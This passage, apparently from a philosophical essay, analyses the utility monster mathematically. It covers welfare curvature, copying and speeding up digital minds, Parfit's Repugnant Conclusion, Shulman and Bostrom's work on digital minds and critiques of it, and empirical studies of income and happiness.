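So far the monster's welfare function has mostly had a different shape from everyone else's. Suppose now that the shape is the same for everybody and the monster differs only by a multiplier, a. With a holding of x, an ordinary person's marginal welfare is x^(−η), and the monster's is a·x^(−η). The curvature η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. Doubling a holding divides marginal welfare by 2^η. If η is 0, returns are constant. If η is 1, doubling a holding halves marginal welfare, as it does when welfare is logarithmic, and if η is 2, it cuts marginal welfare to a quarter.

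At the best division, the monster's marginal welfare equals everyone else's:

a·m^(−η) = p^(−η)

(m/p)^η = a

m/p = a^(1/η).

The monster holds a^(1/η) times as much as each ordinary person. With N ordinary people, its share of the total is a^(1/η) / (N + a^(1/η)).

How much more the monster receives depends heavily on the exponent 1/η. With η at 0.5, a being must hold four times as much before its marginal welfare halves, so the planner must give the monster four times as much as anyone else to cancel a twofold advantage. To cancel a millionfold advantage, she must give it a trillion times as much. With η at 2, a thousand times as much would cancel that millionfold advantage.

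The table applies the formula to eight billion people and one monster with a multiplier of a million. The last column gives the multiplier the monster would need to take half of everything.

| Curvature η | Fall in marginal welfare when a holding doubles | Monster's units for each unit a person holds | Monster's share | Multiplier needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 10¹² | 99.2% | about 89,000 |
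| 0.6 | 34% | 10¹⁰ | 56% | about 875,000 |
| 0.75 | 41% | 10⁸ | 1.2% | about 27 million |
| 1 | 50% | 10⁶ | 0.0125% | 8 billion |
| 2 | 75% | 10³ | 0.0000125% | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ |

At a curvature of 0.5, each person keeps less than a hundredth of an equal share, even though the monster's returns diminish at the same rate as everyone else's. The nematode argument is still correct that the planner gives something to everybody, but the outcome is close to the one Nozick described. At a curvature of 0.75, the same monster takes little more than one per cent of all resources. A critic and a defender of utilitarianism could therefore agree that the monster is a million times as efficient and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree modestly about η.

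The table also shows that the monster's share depends on both the multiplier and the curvature, not just on whether welfare has a ceiling. When η is 1 or less, welfare is unbounded, yet the monster's share in the table ranges from 0.0125 to 99.2 per cent. When η is greater than 1, everyone's welfare has a ceiling, but a monster with a large enough multiplier still takes most of the resources. With η at 2, it would take about 93 per cent if its multiplier were 10²², which may be absurd but is compatible with the ceiling.

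The multiplier is easy to misunderstand. When Chappell calls the monster more efficient than ordinary people, this could mean that it gets a million times as much welfare as we do from the same resources, or that it makes the same resources go a million times further. In a 2008 comment on the Wikipedia talk page, someone imagined a person who makes one glass of lemonade from a lemon and a monster who makes a hundred glasses from an identical lemon. The editor Yamara replied that this monster needs only a hundredth of the resources to be equally happy.

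Yamara's reply raises the possibility that an efficient being should receive *less*. Suppose the monster enjoys lemonade as other people do, but gets k glasses from each lemon. With x lemons, it has the welfare of an ordinary person with kx lemons. Its marginal welfare per lemon is k·(kx)^(−η) = k^(1−η)·x^(−η), so its multiplier is k^(1−η) rather than k. By the earlier formula, its holding relative to an ordinary person's is k^((1−η)/η).

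With k at 100 and η at 1, the ratio is 1, and the monster gets the same number of lemons as everyone else. Each lemon yields a hundred times as much lemonade, but the monster already has a hundred times as much to drink, and the two effects cancel out. With η at 2, it gets a tenth as many lemons as an ordinary person, because it already has so much lemonade. With η at 0.5, it gets a hundred times as many. The monster's efficiency gets it a larger share only if returns diminish more slowly than they do under logarithmic utility. The planner equalizes marginal welfare, which doesn't necessarily make the monster exactly as happy as everyone else, though Yamara's remark might suggest that it should. When η is 1, the monster ends up happier than its neighbours on the same number of lemons.

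### A monster that satiates more slowly

The nematode argument explicitly allows for a monster whose returns diminish more slowly than other people's. In that case the ratio between the monster's holdings and theirs is not fixed, and the size of the stock of resources matters again.

Let people have a curvature of 2 and the monster a curvature of 1. An ordinary person's marginal welfare is then 1/p², and the monster's is a/m. Setting these equal gives

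m = a·p².

Whenever each person's holding doubles, the monster's quadruples, so its share rises toward 1 as the total stock of resources grows. This may seem to prove Nozick right, since any monster that satiates more slowly than we do will end up with nearly all the resources if the world becomes rich enough.

The total stock of resources may have to grow a great deal before the monster holds half of it. Suppose that a is 1, so that the monster has no advantage over a person when each of them holds one unit. The monster starts with about one unit. When each person has a million units, the monster has a trillion, but the eight billion people together have 8,000 times as much, so the monster's share is only about 0.0125 per cent. Its share reaches half when its p² units equal the 8 × 10⁹·p units that everyone else holds, which happens when p, the number of units each person holds, is eight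 billion. The total stock is then 1.28 × 10²⁰ units, about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ times as large as at the start. This would take nearly 1,200 years at a steady growth rate of two per cent a year with no increase in population.

By then, each person would own as much as the whole world owned at the beginning. Their holdings would be only half of an equal share, and falling, but their welfare would be close to the highest that people with a curvature of 2 can reach. By contrast, the monster with constant returns of 10 per unit keeps everyone else at a tenth of a unit no matter how much the economy grows, so their share also falls but their welfare does not rise.

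If the monster also has a multiplier of a million, its share passes half much sooner, once the stock has grown 16,000-fold. That would take about 490 years at two per cent annual growth, and each person would then have 8,000 units.

Slower satiation can also matter immediately, without any growth. If people again have logarithmic welfare, with a curvature of 1, and the monster has a curvature of 0.5 and a multiplier of a million, the planner needs a/√m = 1/p, so m = a²·p². With the original eight billion units, each person keeps about 0.086 of a unit and the monster gets 91 per cent of the total. A monster with the same multiplier and logarithmic welfare got 0.0125 per cent, so the whole difference comes from how fast the monster's returns fall.

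For any pair of curvatures, the formula is m = a^(1/η₁)·p^(η₂/η₁), where η₁ belongs to the monster and η₂ to everyone else. Growth increases the monster's share if η₂ is larger and reduces it if η₁ is larger, because the monster then satiates faster than people do. So a monster that seems harmless in a poor world may absorb most of the resources in a richer one, or a large share may become insignificant as resources increase. We can't predict which from the multiplier alone, because when the curvatures differ it describes the monster's advantage at only one level of holdings.

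### What the logarithm guarantees

In all the examples with logarithmic welfare, everyone keeps something because marginal welfare is proportional to 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The formula therefore builds in something like Edgeworth's assumption about having nothing. All the positive curvatures in the table have the same feature, but diminishing returns do not require it.

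If ordinary people's welfare is ln(1 + x) instead of ln x, their returns still diminish and their welfare still has no ceiling, but their marginal gain starts at 1 per unit instead of being infinite. A monster that gains a constant 10 per unit then takes the entire stock, because nobody else gains that much from a unit. With ln x, each person would have kept a tenth of a unit.

The same change shows the gap in the nematode argument. Suppose again that the monster's welfare is a·ln x. The planner gives it everything until its marginal welfare falls to 1, which happens when it holds a units. If the multiplier a is a million, the planner begins to share after giving the monster a million units. The monster ends with about two million units, or 0.025 per cent of the stock, and everyone else loses little. If the multiplier is eight billion, the planner follows the commenter's procedure exactly,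 but the monster receives all eight billion units before the sharing can begin.

Neither formula is obviously more realistic for people who have very little. According to the logarithm, a person loses as much welfare falling from a millionth of a unit to half a millionth as falling from one unit to half a unit. But a person with either a millionth of a unit or half a millionth would probably die. It is more natural to assume that people need some minimum to survive and get no benefit from any smaller amount.

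Suppose that this minimum is 0.2 of a unit. A person with at least that much has a welfare of 5 + ln x, and a person with less dies and has a welfare of 0. Someone living on exactly 0.2 has a welfare of about 3.4. The level of a person's welfare does matter here, because the planner has to compare the person living with the person dying. If the monster gets 10 from every unit, giving it a person's last 0.2 of a unit would add 2 to total welfare, but the person's death would subtract 3.4. The planner therefore keeps everyone alive at the minimum, and the monster takes 80 per cent, less than it took under the plain logarithm.

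If the monster gets 20 from every unit, the same transfer produces a gain of 4 and a loss of 3.4. The planner therefore gives the monster everything, and all eight billion people die. Under the plain logarithm, each of them would have kept a twentieth of a unit, which is too little to live on.

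## How copying, speed and longer life can restore constant returns

A growing group of beings can keep benefiting from more resources even if each member satiates. If Ann already has ten units, an eleventh adds nothing to her welfare, but a second Ann with the same schedule and no resources would gain 10 from it. A planner who can create new beings can always find someone whose returns have not yet fallen, so total welfare can keep rising at a steady rate.

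In 1984, Parfit dismissed Nozick's monster as unimaginable, but described "another Utility Monster" that he thought we can imagine, an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living. To imagine it, we need only think of a modest life and a large number of people living it. If there are enough of them, their total welfare exceeds that of a smaller population who live very well, because of the number of lives rather than the quality of any one life. A utilitarian who maximizes the total therefore has to prefer the larger population, an implication Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

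### How many minds to create

Parfit's comparison leaves out the resources each life needs. Suppose a planner has R units of resources and can create as many minds as she likes, and a mind with x units has a welfare of ln x. The zero point of the logarithm was arbitrary while the population was fixed, but it matters now that the planner chooses how many minds exist. A mind with one unit has a welfare of 0, which must mean that its life is neither better nor worse than no life. With less than one unit, its life is worse than no life.

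If the planner creates n minds and divides the stock equally, total welfare is n·ln(R/n). One more mind adds a life worth ln(R/n), but the other minds have to give up resources to support it, and their combined loss is almost exactly 1. So she keeps creating minds while each has a welfare above 1, and stops when

ln(R/n) = 1, so R/n = e ≈ 2.72.

The best plan is therefore to create R/e minds with e units each. Each has a welfare of 1, so the total is also R/e. With a million units, the options look like this:

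| Number of minds | Units for each | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 6,908 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2.3 | about 230,000 |
| about 368,000 | 2.72 | 1 | about 368,000 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 0.69 | about 347,000 |
| about 990,000 | 1.01 | 0.01 | about 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best population has about 27,000 times as much welfare as one mind holding everything. It also has constant returns, because each further unit of resources adds 1/e, or about 0.37, to the best total. Doubling the stock therefore doubles that total, whereas it adds only 0.69 to the welfare of the single mind.

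The row with 990,000 minds is a small version of Parfit's population. Their lives are barely worth living, but together they have more welfare than a thousand minds with a thousand units of resources each, so a utilitarian choosing between the two populations would reach the Repugnant Conclusion. A planner who could choose any number of minds would reject both. Each mind uses a whole unit before its life is worth living, so spreading resources as thinly as possible is wasteful. The best amount of resources per mind depends on how welfare grows with resources, and it need not leave anyone with close to zero welfare.

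### When the number of minds is fixed

If the planner cannot create more minds, returns diminish again. A thousand minds sharing a million units of resources have a total welfare of 6,908, and a second million adds only 693. Spending that second million on new minds would have added about 368,000.

The marginal welfare of this fixed group is 1,000/R, the same as that of a single being with logarithmic welfare and a multiplier of a thousand. In general, O identical minds act like one monster with a multiplier of O. Eight billion copies living alongside eight billion people therefore receive half of all resources, because resources are divided equally among sixteen billion minds. With 790 billion copies, each person has about a hundredth of what they had before the copies existed, even though the copies are no better than people at turning resources into welfare.

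Suppose instead that the planner can keep creating minds. Each unit spent on new minds then adds a constant 0.37 to total utility, while a unit given to an existing person adds less than that once the person has more than e (about 2.72) units. If eight billion people share eight billion units, she creates nobody. If they share 80 billion, an equal share is ten units, but she leaves each person 2.72 and spends the other 73 per cent on new minds. With 800 billion units, 97 per cent goes to new minds and each existing person still has 2.72. The pattern is the same with a single monster whose returns are constant but low.

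### Copying software and the cost of a life

This arithmetic also applies to human beings, since the planner could use the same resources to create more of them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and have welfare of their own, could reproduce much faster than we do and live on far fewer resources. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, partly because they find "utility monster" pejorative. They describe several ways of creating such beings, and think that having several makes it more likely that at least one will work.

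The first route Shulman and Bostrom describe is reproduction. Anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and almost instantly, and people will keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. Population growth that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. They add that if producers keep making digital minds until their wages only just cover their costs, wages could fall below what a human needs to survive. More people would then depend on redistribution, while population growth would make the claims on it "effectively insatiable". If a government raised the income of every existing digital mind, there would soon be more of them to support.

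A growing population whose claims are never satisfied may still have little welfare. Suppose a mind with one unit of resources can just cover its running costs, and its life at that level has zero welfare. A market that creates minds until they reach this level ends in the last row of the table, with a million minds and zero total welfare. The utilitarian planner would have stopped at 368,000 minds. The market outcome is much better if digital minds can live well on the minimum they need to keep running, but copying alone does not guarantee that they can.

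Shulman and Bostrom also note that the owner of a digital mind can delete it and immediately run a newer version on the same hardware, whereas producing even a human baby takes nine months. Vast numbers of mature minds could therefore die young when they might have lived for a long time. If dying young is unfair when others live long lives, these minds would have an especially strong claim to resources that extend their lives.

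The second route is to use fewer resources to support each mind. Digital minds do not need physical housing or transport, and they do not get sick or age. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to support one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which gives 120 mind-months instead of one.

Suppose that every resource goes 120 times as far for a digital mind as for a person, so that its welfare is ln(120x). In Yamara's lemonade example, this kind of efficiency did not increase the lone monster's share under logarithmic welfare, because the monster already had so much to drink. That limit disappears once the planner can create more such minds. Each needs only e/120 of a unit, or about 0.023, so every unit spent on creating them adds about 44 to total welfare instead of 0.37.

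Another unit would do as much good for an existing person only if they had no more than 0.023 of a unit. On this scale, a life with so little is far worse than no life, so the planner would reach a higher total by supporting no human beings. With lower resource requirements, an advantage that was previously harmless therefore gives the planner a reason to replace everyone.

In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers notes that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that supporting digital minds will be cheaper than supporting humans. Shulman and Bostrom mention falling hardware costs but cite no source for the comparison with human subsistence. The figure of ten minds for a year is an illustration, so the calculation based on it shows only what would follow if the figure were right.

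Mathers also objects that they conflate individual and collective outweighing. They define a super-beneficiary by how well one individual turns resources into its own well-being. The fact that digital minds may come to outnumber us is not evidence that any of them does this better than a human, or that digital minds are more efficient as a group than humans are. It means only that digital minds may end up with most of the world's welfare because there are so many of them. Mathers allows that the passage on reproduction may just be in the wrong part of the paper.

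The objection is correct that copying doesn't make individual digital minds super-beneficiaries, since each has the same logarithmic welfare as a person. It is also correct that numbers alone don't show greater efficiency. If a new digital mind and a new human need the same resources, the planner has no reason to prefer the digital mind. But where resources go depends on how much welfare the *next* unit would add, and a group can keep that amount from falling only if it can grow. An expanding group can therefore take nearly all of the resources even if every member is ordinary. Unlike copying, needing fewer resources to live does make each digital mind more efficient, and it also raises the constant rate at which the group gains welfare.

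### One very long life

The same reasoning applies to one individual whose life can be extended. Suppose a year lived on y units of resources has welfare ln y, and the welfare of a life is the sum over its years. Someone who spreads x units evenly over K years gets K·ln(x/K). This is highest when K = x/e, where it equals x/e. With a million units, the best life lasts about 368,000 years and has a welfare of about 368,000. Lifetime welfare therefore has constant returns to resources, even though each year has diminishing returns, as long as more resources can add more years.

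If lifespan is fixed at K years, returns diminish again, and the individual acts like a monster with a multiplier of K. Ponthiere mentions a related puzzle, which Cowen named the Methuselah Paradox. In this puzzle, a long enough life with barely positive welfare each year contains more total welfare than a 200-year life, however ecstatic.

A long life also helps us imagine the enormous range of welfare that Parfit's argument requires of a lone monster. Eight billion good human lives of eighty years each, placed end to end, would last 640 billion years, more than forty times the present age of the universe. We can easily picture any one year of such a life, though not the whole. The monster would still need an enormous stock of resources that it could save. In any one year, someone who will live for a million years needs no more food than her neighbour, so she takes a large share only of things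 that can be stored, such as money or fuel.

Ponthiere uses longevity to test his account of monsters, but he first has to allow for groups. Under his original definition, a monster with an exact replica doesn't count as a monster, because the replica's marginal welfare is just as high. He thinks it hardly matters whether one being takes nearly everything or two or three do, and he points out that Nozick wrote of monsters in the plural. He therefore defines a collective monster as a group, not necessarily a minority, that leaves each ordinary person at most a fraction S of an equal share.

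Belonging to such a group is easier than being a monster alone. With a hundred units, nine ordinary people and S at 0.1, a lone monster's ninety-first unit had to be worth at least as much as an ordinary person's first. With a replica and ten more units, the two monsters hold 101 units between them, so each needs only its fifty-first unit to be worth that much.

Ponthiere then considers O long-lived people and N ordinary people who get the same welfare from resources in each period of life. The long-lived have K times as many periods. If an ordinary life with x units has a welfare of U(x), a long life with x units has K·U(x/K), and its marginal welfare is U′(x/K). At the best division, a long-lived person receives K times as much as an ordinary one, which gives both the same amount per period. If X is the total stock, each ordinary person gets X/(N + OK), compared with an equal share of X/(N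 + O). Ponthiere's Proposition 1 states that the long-lived are a collective monster exactly when

K > 1/S + (1/S − 1)·N/O.

For real populations, the effect is mild. The median age at death in Australia is 84 for women and 78 for men. Ponthiere estimates that the longer-lived half of the population live about 40 per cent longer on average than the other half, so K is 1.4. The longer-lived half meet his condition only if S is above 0.83, which means that the shorter-lived keep about 83 per cent of an equal share. Ponthiere says that few people would call this unacceptable predation.

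Ordinary people would get as little as a tenth of an equal share only if others lived much longer than they did. If the two groups were the same size, the long-lived group would have to live nineteen times as long. A single long-lived person among eight billion would have to live about 72 billion times as long. Adding more long-lived people lowers the required multiple, but never below ten.

Ponthiere's measure does not detect copying alone. If everyone lives equally long, K is 1 and each person gets an equal share, however many copies there are. The 790 billion copies are therefore not a collective monster by his definition, even though they leave each person with a hundredth of what they once had. To count this as absorption, we have to compare each person's share with the one they had before the copies existed.

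### Running a mind faster

A digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years, or years as it experiences them, in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and conclude that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think thousands of times faster than we do, perhaps millions. They treat subjective time as the right measure of how much well-being an extended life brings.

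A mind can use extra resources to run faster, because higher speeds require more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains to be close to linear at low speeds. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that doubling a mind's speed would require close to double the hardware, up to speeds well above ours. As speeds approach the limits of technology, each further increase requires more resources.

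With a speed limit, returns are therefore roughly constant for a while and then diminish. Suppose that eight billion people have 80 billion units, and one digital mind can run up to a million times faster than a person, with a welfare of ln y from each subjective year on y units. While the mind can still speed up, it gains about 0.37 from each unit, more than the 0.1 that a person with ten units would gain from another. At top speed, it has a million subjective years in every calendar year and cannot add more. It then acts like the logarithmic monster with a multiplier of a million and receives ten million units, or about 0.0125 per cent of the stock. Such fast minds would receive a large share only if there were a great many of them.

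### Whether subjective time measures welfare

The argument from speed also assumes that a subjective year of experience is worth as much when it takes an hour as when it takes a year. Mogensen (2025) disputes this in *Welfare and Felt Duration*. He argues that no account of felt duration makes it plausible that a pain is worse just because it feels longer, if its intensity and objective duration stay the same. He suggests that the same goes for pleasure.

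He first separates felt duration from beliefs about duration. If a pain lasts six minutes and the sufferer always believes it lasted five, the false belief does not make the pain less bad. So if felt duration matters, the difference must be in the experience itself.

On one theory, time seems slow when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. This could explain why people in car accidents often report that everything slowed down. Mogensen replies that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts speed up while it lasts. Faster thought might draw attention to the pain and so make it worse, but only by making it more intense.

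Another theory divides experience into frames, like those of a film, so that an event feels longer when it fills more frames. Mogensen finds it hard to see why the number of frames should matter if pain is present the whole time. It could matter if each frame were a brief burst of pain followed by an unconscious gap. Speeding up experience might then shorten the gaps, but the pain would be worse because it filled more objective time. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, closing the gaps makes the pain at most 1 + y/x times as bad. When bursts and gaps are equally long, speed can at most double it. A millionfold increase would be possible only if we were normally conscious for about a millionth of our waking lives.

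Many people find it obvious that speed makes no difference to the value of a simulated life. Mogensen imagines recording all the neural activity of a woman called Simone and simulating her life on computers of different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but they feel the same to the person living them, so they seem equally good for that person.

In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of the paper, Mogensen denies that two experiences must be equally good or bad if they are indistinguishable from the inside. If time is continuous, we can pair the instants of a one-second pain one-to-one with those of a two-second pain. The paired instants may feel the same, but he thinks the two-second pain is surely worse.

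Commenters on the summary questioned whether this applies to digital minds. Vasco suggested that a digital mind's experience might be a sum of discrete states, so running the same states more slowly would not add any experience. Mogensen replied that each state might still last for more or fewer basic moments of time. Another commenter observed that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between signals without slowing the signals themselves. If nothing is conscious during the wait, the slow simulation contains no more experience than the fast one.

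This last comment is a serious problem for the simulation case, because it means the two runs could have equal value even if only objective duration counts. It also suggests that speeding up a mostly idle computer could greatly increase welfare until the idle time ran out. But it does not show that a mind whose signals travel faster has more welfare per hour than we do.

Jason Schukraft, who has studied subjective time in animals, argues from an analogy with intensity. An electric shock matters because of how bad it feels, not how strong the current is, so perhaps duration also matters because of how long it feels. Mogensen replies that the relevant contrast is between how long the shock lasts and how long the *pain* lasts, and that we can measure the pain's duration by the clock. Schukraft put the probability that animals' rates of experience differ in morally relevant ways at 70 per cent.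 Mogensen puts it at 10 to 30 per cent, though he says his view isn't very stable. He would also give much less weight to the welfare of fast digital minds.

Mogensen admits that he cannot rule out a better theory of felt duration. Even if he is right, his view casts doubt only on the gains from speed. Suppose the hardware needed to run one mind a thousand times faster could instead run a thousand copies at normal speed. Measured in clock time, the fast mind would have one year of experience per year, while the copies would have a thousand in total. A utilitarian who accepted Mogensen's view would therefore have a reason to use the hardware for copies, and the group's returns would remain constant.

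### One monster or many people

Some people accept that a group could absorb everything but deny that it would be a utility monster. The issue came up in the comments on Ghatanathoah's post *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, which tried to stop the monster by valuing equality for its own sake. One commenter imagined a monster whose brain consists of 10⁴⁰ parallel processes, each with humanlike intelligence, that control its body together. Eating people lets it run more processes. The commenter pointed out that valuing equality would then also favour feeding humanity to the monster.

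If all resources were divided equally among these processes and eight billion people, humanity would get less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. Copying is therefore a problem for egalitarians as well as utilitarians, provided that each process counts as someone.

Ghatanathoah replied that this would be a crowd of people piloting a giant robot that can give birth to more people, not a utility monster, which has to be one distinct individual. In Ghatanathoah's view, feeding someone to the robot would be like killing a person so that a new one could be born. Ghatanathoah rejected such a replacement partly because existing people deserve special consideration, and partly because the victim would have a much shorter life than the people who replaced them.

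In response, someone argued that an ethical theory has a problem if it depends on what counts as a distinct individual. We can imagine separate pilots merging into a single hive mind in small steps, or a surgeon dividing one brain in two and giving each half a robot body. A further reply was to count sets of preferences instead of individuals, so that nobody could gain a right to everything by copying themselves. The writer conceded that two people's preferences might then stop counting separately when the people merged and count separately again when they split.

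Shulman and Bostrom leave open a similar question, whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If identical copies count only once, the planner gains nothing by making them. But she could make each copy slightly different, or let them have different experiences, and then it would be hard to deny that they were separate minds.

Whether we call the 10⁴⁰ processes one monster or many people doesn't change how a utilitarian would divide resources, as long as their total welfare is the same. Ghatanathoah's distinction between killing an existing person and creating a new one raises the separate question of whether anyone has a reason to create the new minds.

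### Refusing to create new beneficiaries

Copying gives constant returns only if the welfare of a new mind counts as a reason to create it. Many people think that improving the lives of existing people is good but that creating new happy people is neutral. A planner who holds this view will keep spending resources on existing minds even when they gain almost nothing more, rather than create new minds that would gain a lot.

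Mathers defends this position against an argument he attributes to Shulman and Bostrom. They reject strict person-affecting views, on which an act can be good only if it makes a particular person better off, because such views seem to leave us no reason to prevent climate change from harming people who don't yet exist. Mathers agrees that strict views probably fail, since climate policy can also change which people are born. But one can reject those views and still hold that creating happy people is neutral, so Shulman and Bostrom would need a separate argument against that claim.

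The claim blocks the argument only until the new minds exist. Suppose the planner refuses to create any, but a company makes 790 billion of them without asking her. She must then count their welfare, and her reason for not creating them does not justify ignoring them. If their welfare is logarithmic, she must give each of them the same share as each person, so together they get 99 per cent of the resources even if their number never grows again.

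The claim also does not rule out longer lives or, if subjective time is what counts, faster ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an existing mind can benefit from running faster, so even a strict person-affecting view can count its gain. A planner who considers new lives neutral may therefore want to prevent others from creating digital minds, because once they exist she will owe them a share and may also have reason to give them more time.

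## Why human welfare satiates, and whether other minds must

In the arithmetic of copying, each digital mind had the same logarithmic welfare curve as a person. Economists base that curve on human beings. It might apply to any possible mind, or it might only describe how creatures like us respond to having more. If it only describes us, a single engineered mind might keep benefiting from more resources without making copies.

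### Income and happiness

Researchers disagree about how far returns fall even for humans. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents. They separated emotional well-being, the quality of a person's everyday feelings, from life evaluation, a person's judgment of their life as a whole. People rated their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), and answered yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before, such as whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment or worry.

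Ladder scores rose steadily with the logarithm of income. Feelings also improved with income at first, but people in households earning more than $120,000 a year felt no better than those earning $90,000 to $120,000. Kahneman and Deaton inferred that emotional well-being stops rising at about $75,000.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt right then, and collected 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with almost the same slope below and above $80,000.

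On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, so moving from $20,000 to $40,000 helps as much as moving from $200,000 to $400,000, which takes ten times as many dollars. Killingsworth's slope is about 0.08 of a standard deviation per doubling. Kahneman and Deaton connect this pattern to Weber's law, under which people notice changes in light or sound by their percentage size rather than their absolute size. They also warn that a graph of well-being against dollars looks nearly flat at high incomes, which has misled people into thinking that money stops mattering. Satiation would require a true plateau, like the one at $75,000.

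Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reports that happiness levelled off at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. In the middle of the range it kept rising with the logarithm of income, and among the happiest 30 per cent it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The paper suggests that money does not relieve the miseries that remain at higher incomes, such as bereavement and depression. All these effects are small. The median person with a household income of $250,000 scored only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the median person with $15,000, a difference of four doublings of income.

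The $100,000 threshold was the old $75,000 adjusted for inflation. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objected that the three researchers had assumed this threshold instead of estimating it, and that their method allowed happiness to jump at that income. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, used the same data but chose the threshold that fit them best. He found a plateau above about $200,000 at every level of happiness.

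But his curve also has a jump. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, required the curve to be continuous, since a slightly higher income should not suddenly change how people feel. With that requirement, the plateau above $200,000 disappeared for everyone except the least happy. The best-fitting threshold moved to $500,000, and the data have only one income bracket above that, so the flat section depends on a single average. Derlin and colleagues conclude that whether people are found to satiate depends heavily on the form of curve a researcher chooses, and they do not claim to have settled the question.

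Few surveys include the very rich. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy groups of 49 and 2,129 people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, people with low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7 on average, and the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6. The wealthy groups did not report their moment-to-moment feelings, and the comparison does not show that their money made them satisfied.

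None of these studies establishes an income above which more money stops benefiting people in general. Their results are much more consistent in showing that each extra dollar is worth less than the last.

### How fast human returns fall

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated η, the curvature of human welfare, which determined the monster's share in the earlier examples. They used six surveys of happiness and life satisfaction, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. For each survey, they found the η that best fitted people's answers after allowing for age, sex, education, marriage and employment. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37).

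The agreement is impressive because estimates from people's choices about risk vary from 0 to more than 10. Two of the surveys, one in Germany and one in Britain, followed the same people for years. When Layard and colleagues looked only at changes within each person's life, well-being still rose roughly with the logarithm of income, so the pattern is less likely to be due only to cheerful people earning more.

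With a curvature of 1.26, returns fall slightly faster than under a logarithm. Doubling someone's income cuts the value of another dollar by 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under a logarithm. Each doubling also adds about 16 per cent less welfare than the one before, so the total gain approaches a limit. An endless series of doublings would add about six times as much welfare as the first doubling, or between four and ten times as much as the first doubling across the confidence interval.

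If the curvature were exactly 1, human welfare would have no ceiling, so whether it has one depends on small differences in the estimate. These surveys can't really settle the question, because Layard and colleagues left out people with extreme incomes and assumed that curvature is the same at every income. Their estimate is good evidence about people with ordinary incomes, but weak evidence about what a person would gain from a billion dollars, and weaker still about what another kind of mind would gain.

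### When the scale runs out

Some apparent satiation comes from the survey questions. Someone who says yes when asked whether they felt happy yesterday cannot report feeling happier still. Killingsworth points out that in the studies that found a plateau, more than 70 per cent of answers from even the poorest group were at the maximum for positive feeling. On his continuous scale, only 5.5 per cent of answers were at the top. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the yes-or-no questions to a dementia test, which can distinguish degrees of impairment but not degrees of intelligence, because most people pass it easily.

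Research on countries shows a similar pattern. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which covers 33 European countries, reports that people's feelings improve with national income when surveys use several questions with graded answers. It suggests that earlier work may have found weaker results partly because of poor measurement.

Even a scale with many steps has a highest possible rating. Layard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated the lengths of noises from 1 to 7. The ratings rose more and more slowly as the noises got longer. When people could use any numbers they liked, their ratings were roughly proportional to the actual lengths. If people compress their reports of happiness in the same way, the welfare they gain from extra resources may diminish more slowly than their answers suggest.

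Layard and colleagues tested for this by looking at how much a person's answers vary from year to year for no visible reason. The answers varied less near the top of the scale, which suggests that people squeeze them together there. Correcting for this lowered the estimated curvature only from 1.26 to 1.24, because income has a weak effect on the answers. In the German survey, income has to roughly quadruple to move someone up one step on a scale from 0 to 10, so rich and poor people mostly use the same part of the scale.

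That reassurance does not apply to a utility monster. Suppose a being has constant returns and rates its happiness from 0 to 10 each year as its resources grow. It soon answers 10 and keeps doing so every year afterwards. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the monster was satiated, although each unit of resources still added as much happiness as the first.

### Boredom, adaptation and the order of purchases

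Several different processes could make a person's returns diminish, and they would not all carry over to other minds.

Any good becomes less enjoyable when we have a lot of it at once. A fifth slice of cake gives less pleasure than the first because the eater is full or tired of the taste. This effect is usually temporary and limited to that good. The same person might enjoy a concert straight after the cake, and would enjoy cake again the next day.

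People also get used to what they have. Kahneman and Deaton note that the pleasure of a raise is likely to be transient. If two people whose incomes differ by $100,000 traded places, the joy and misery they felt at first would be much greater than the lasting difference in happiness between them. Adaptation is not always complete, though. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites evidence that marriage and unemployment can change people's long-run happiness.

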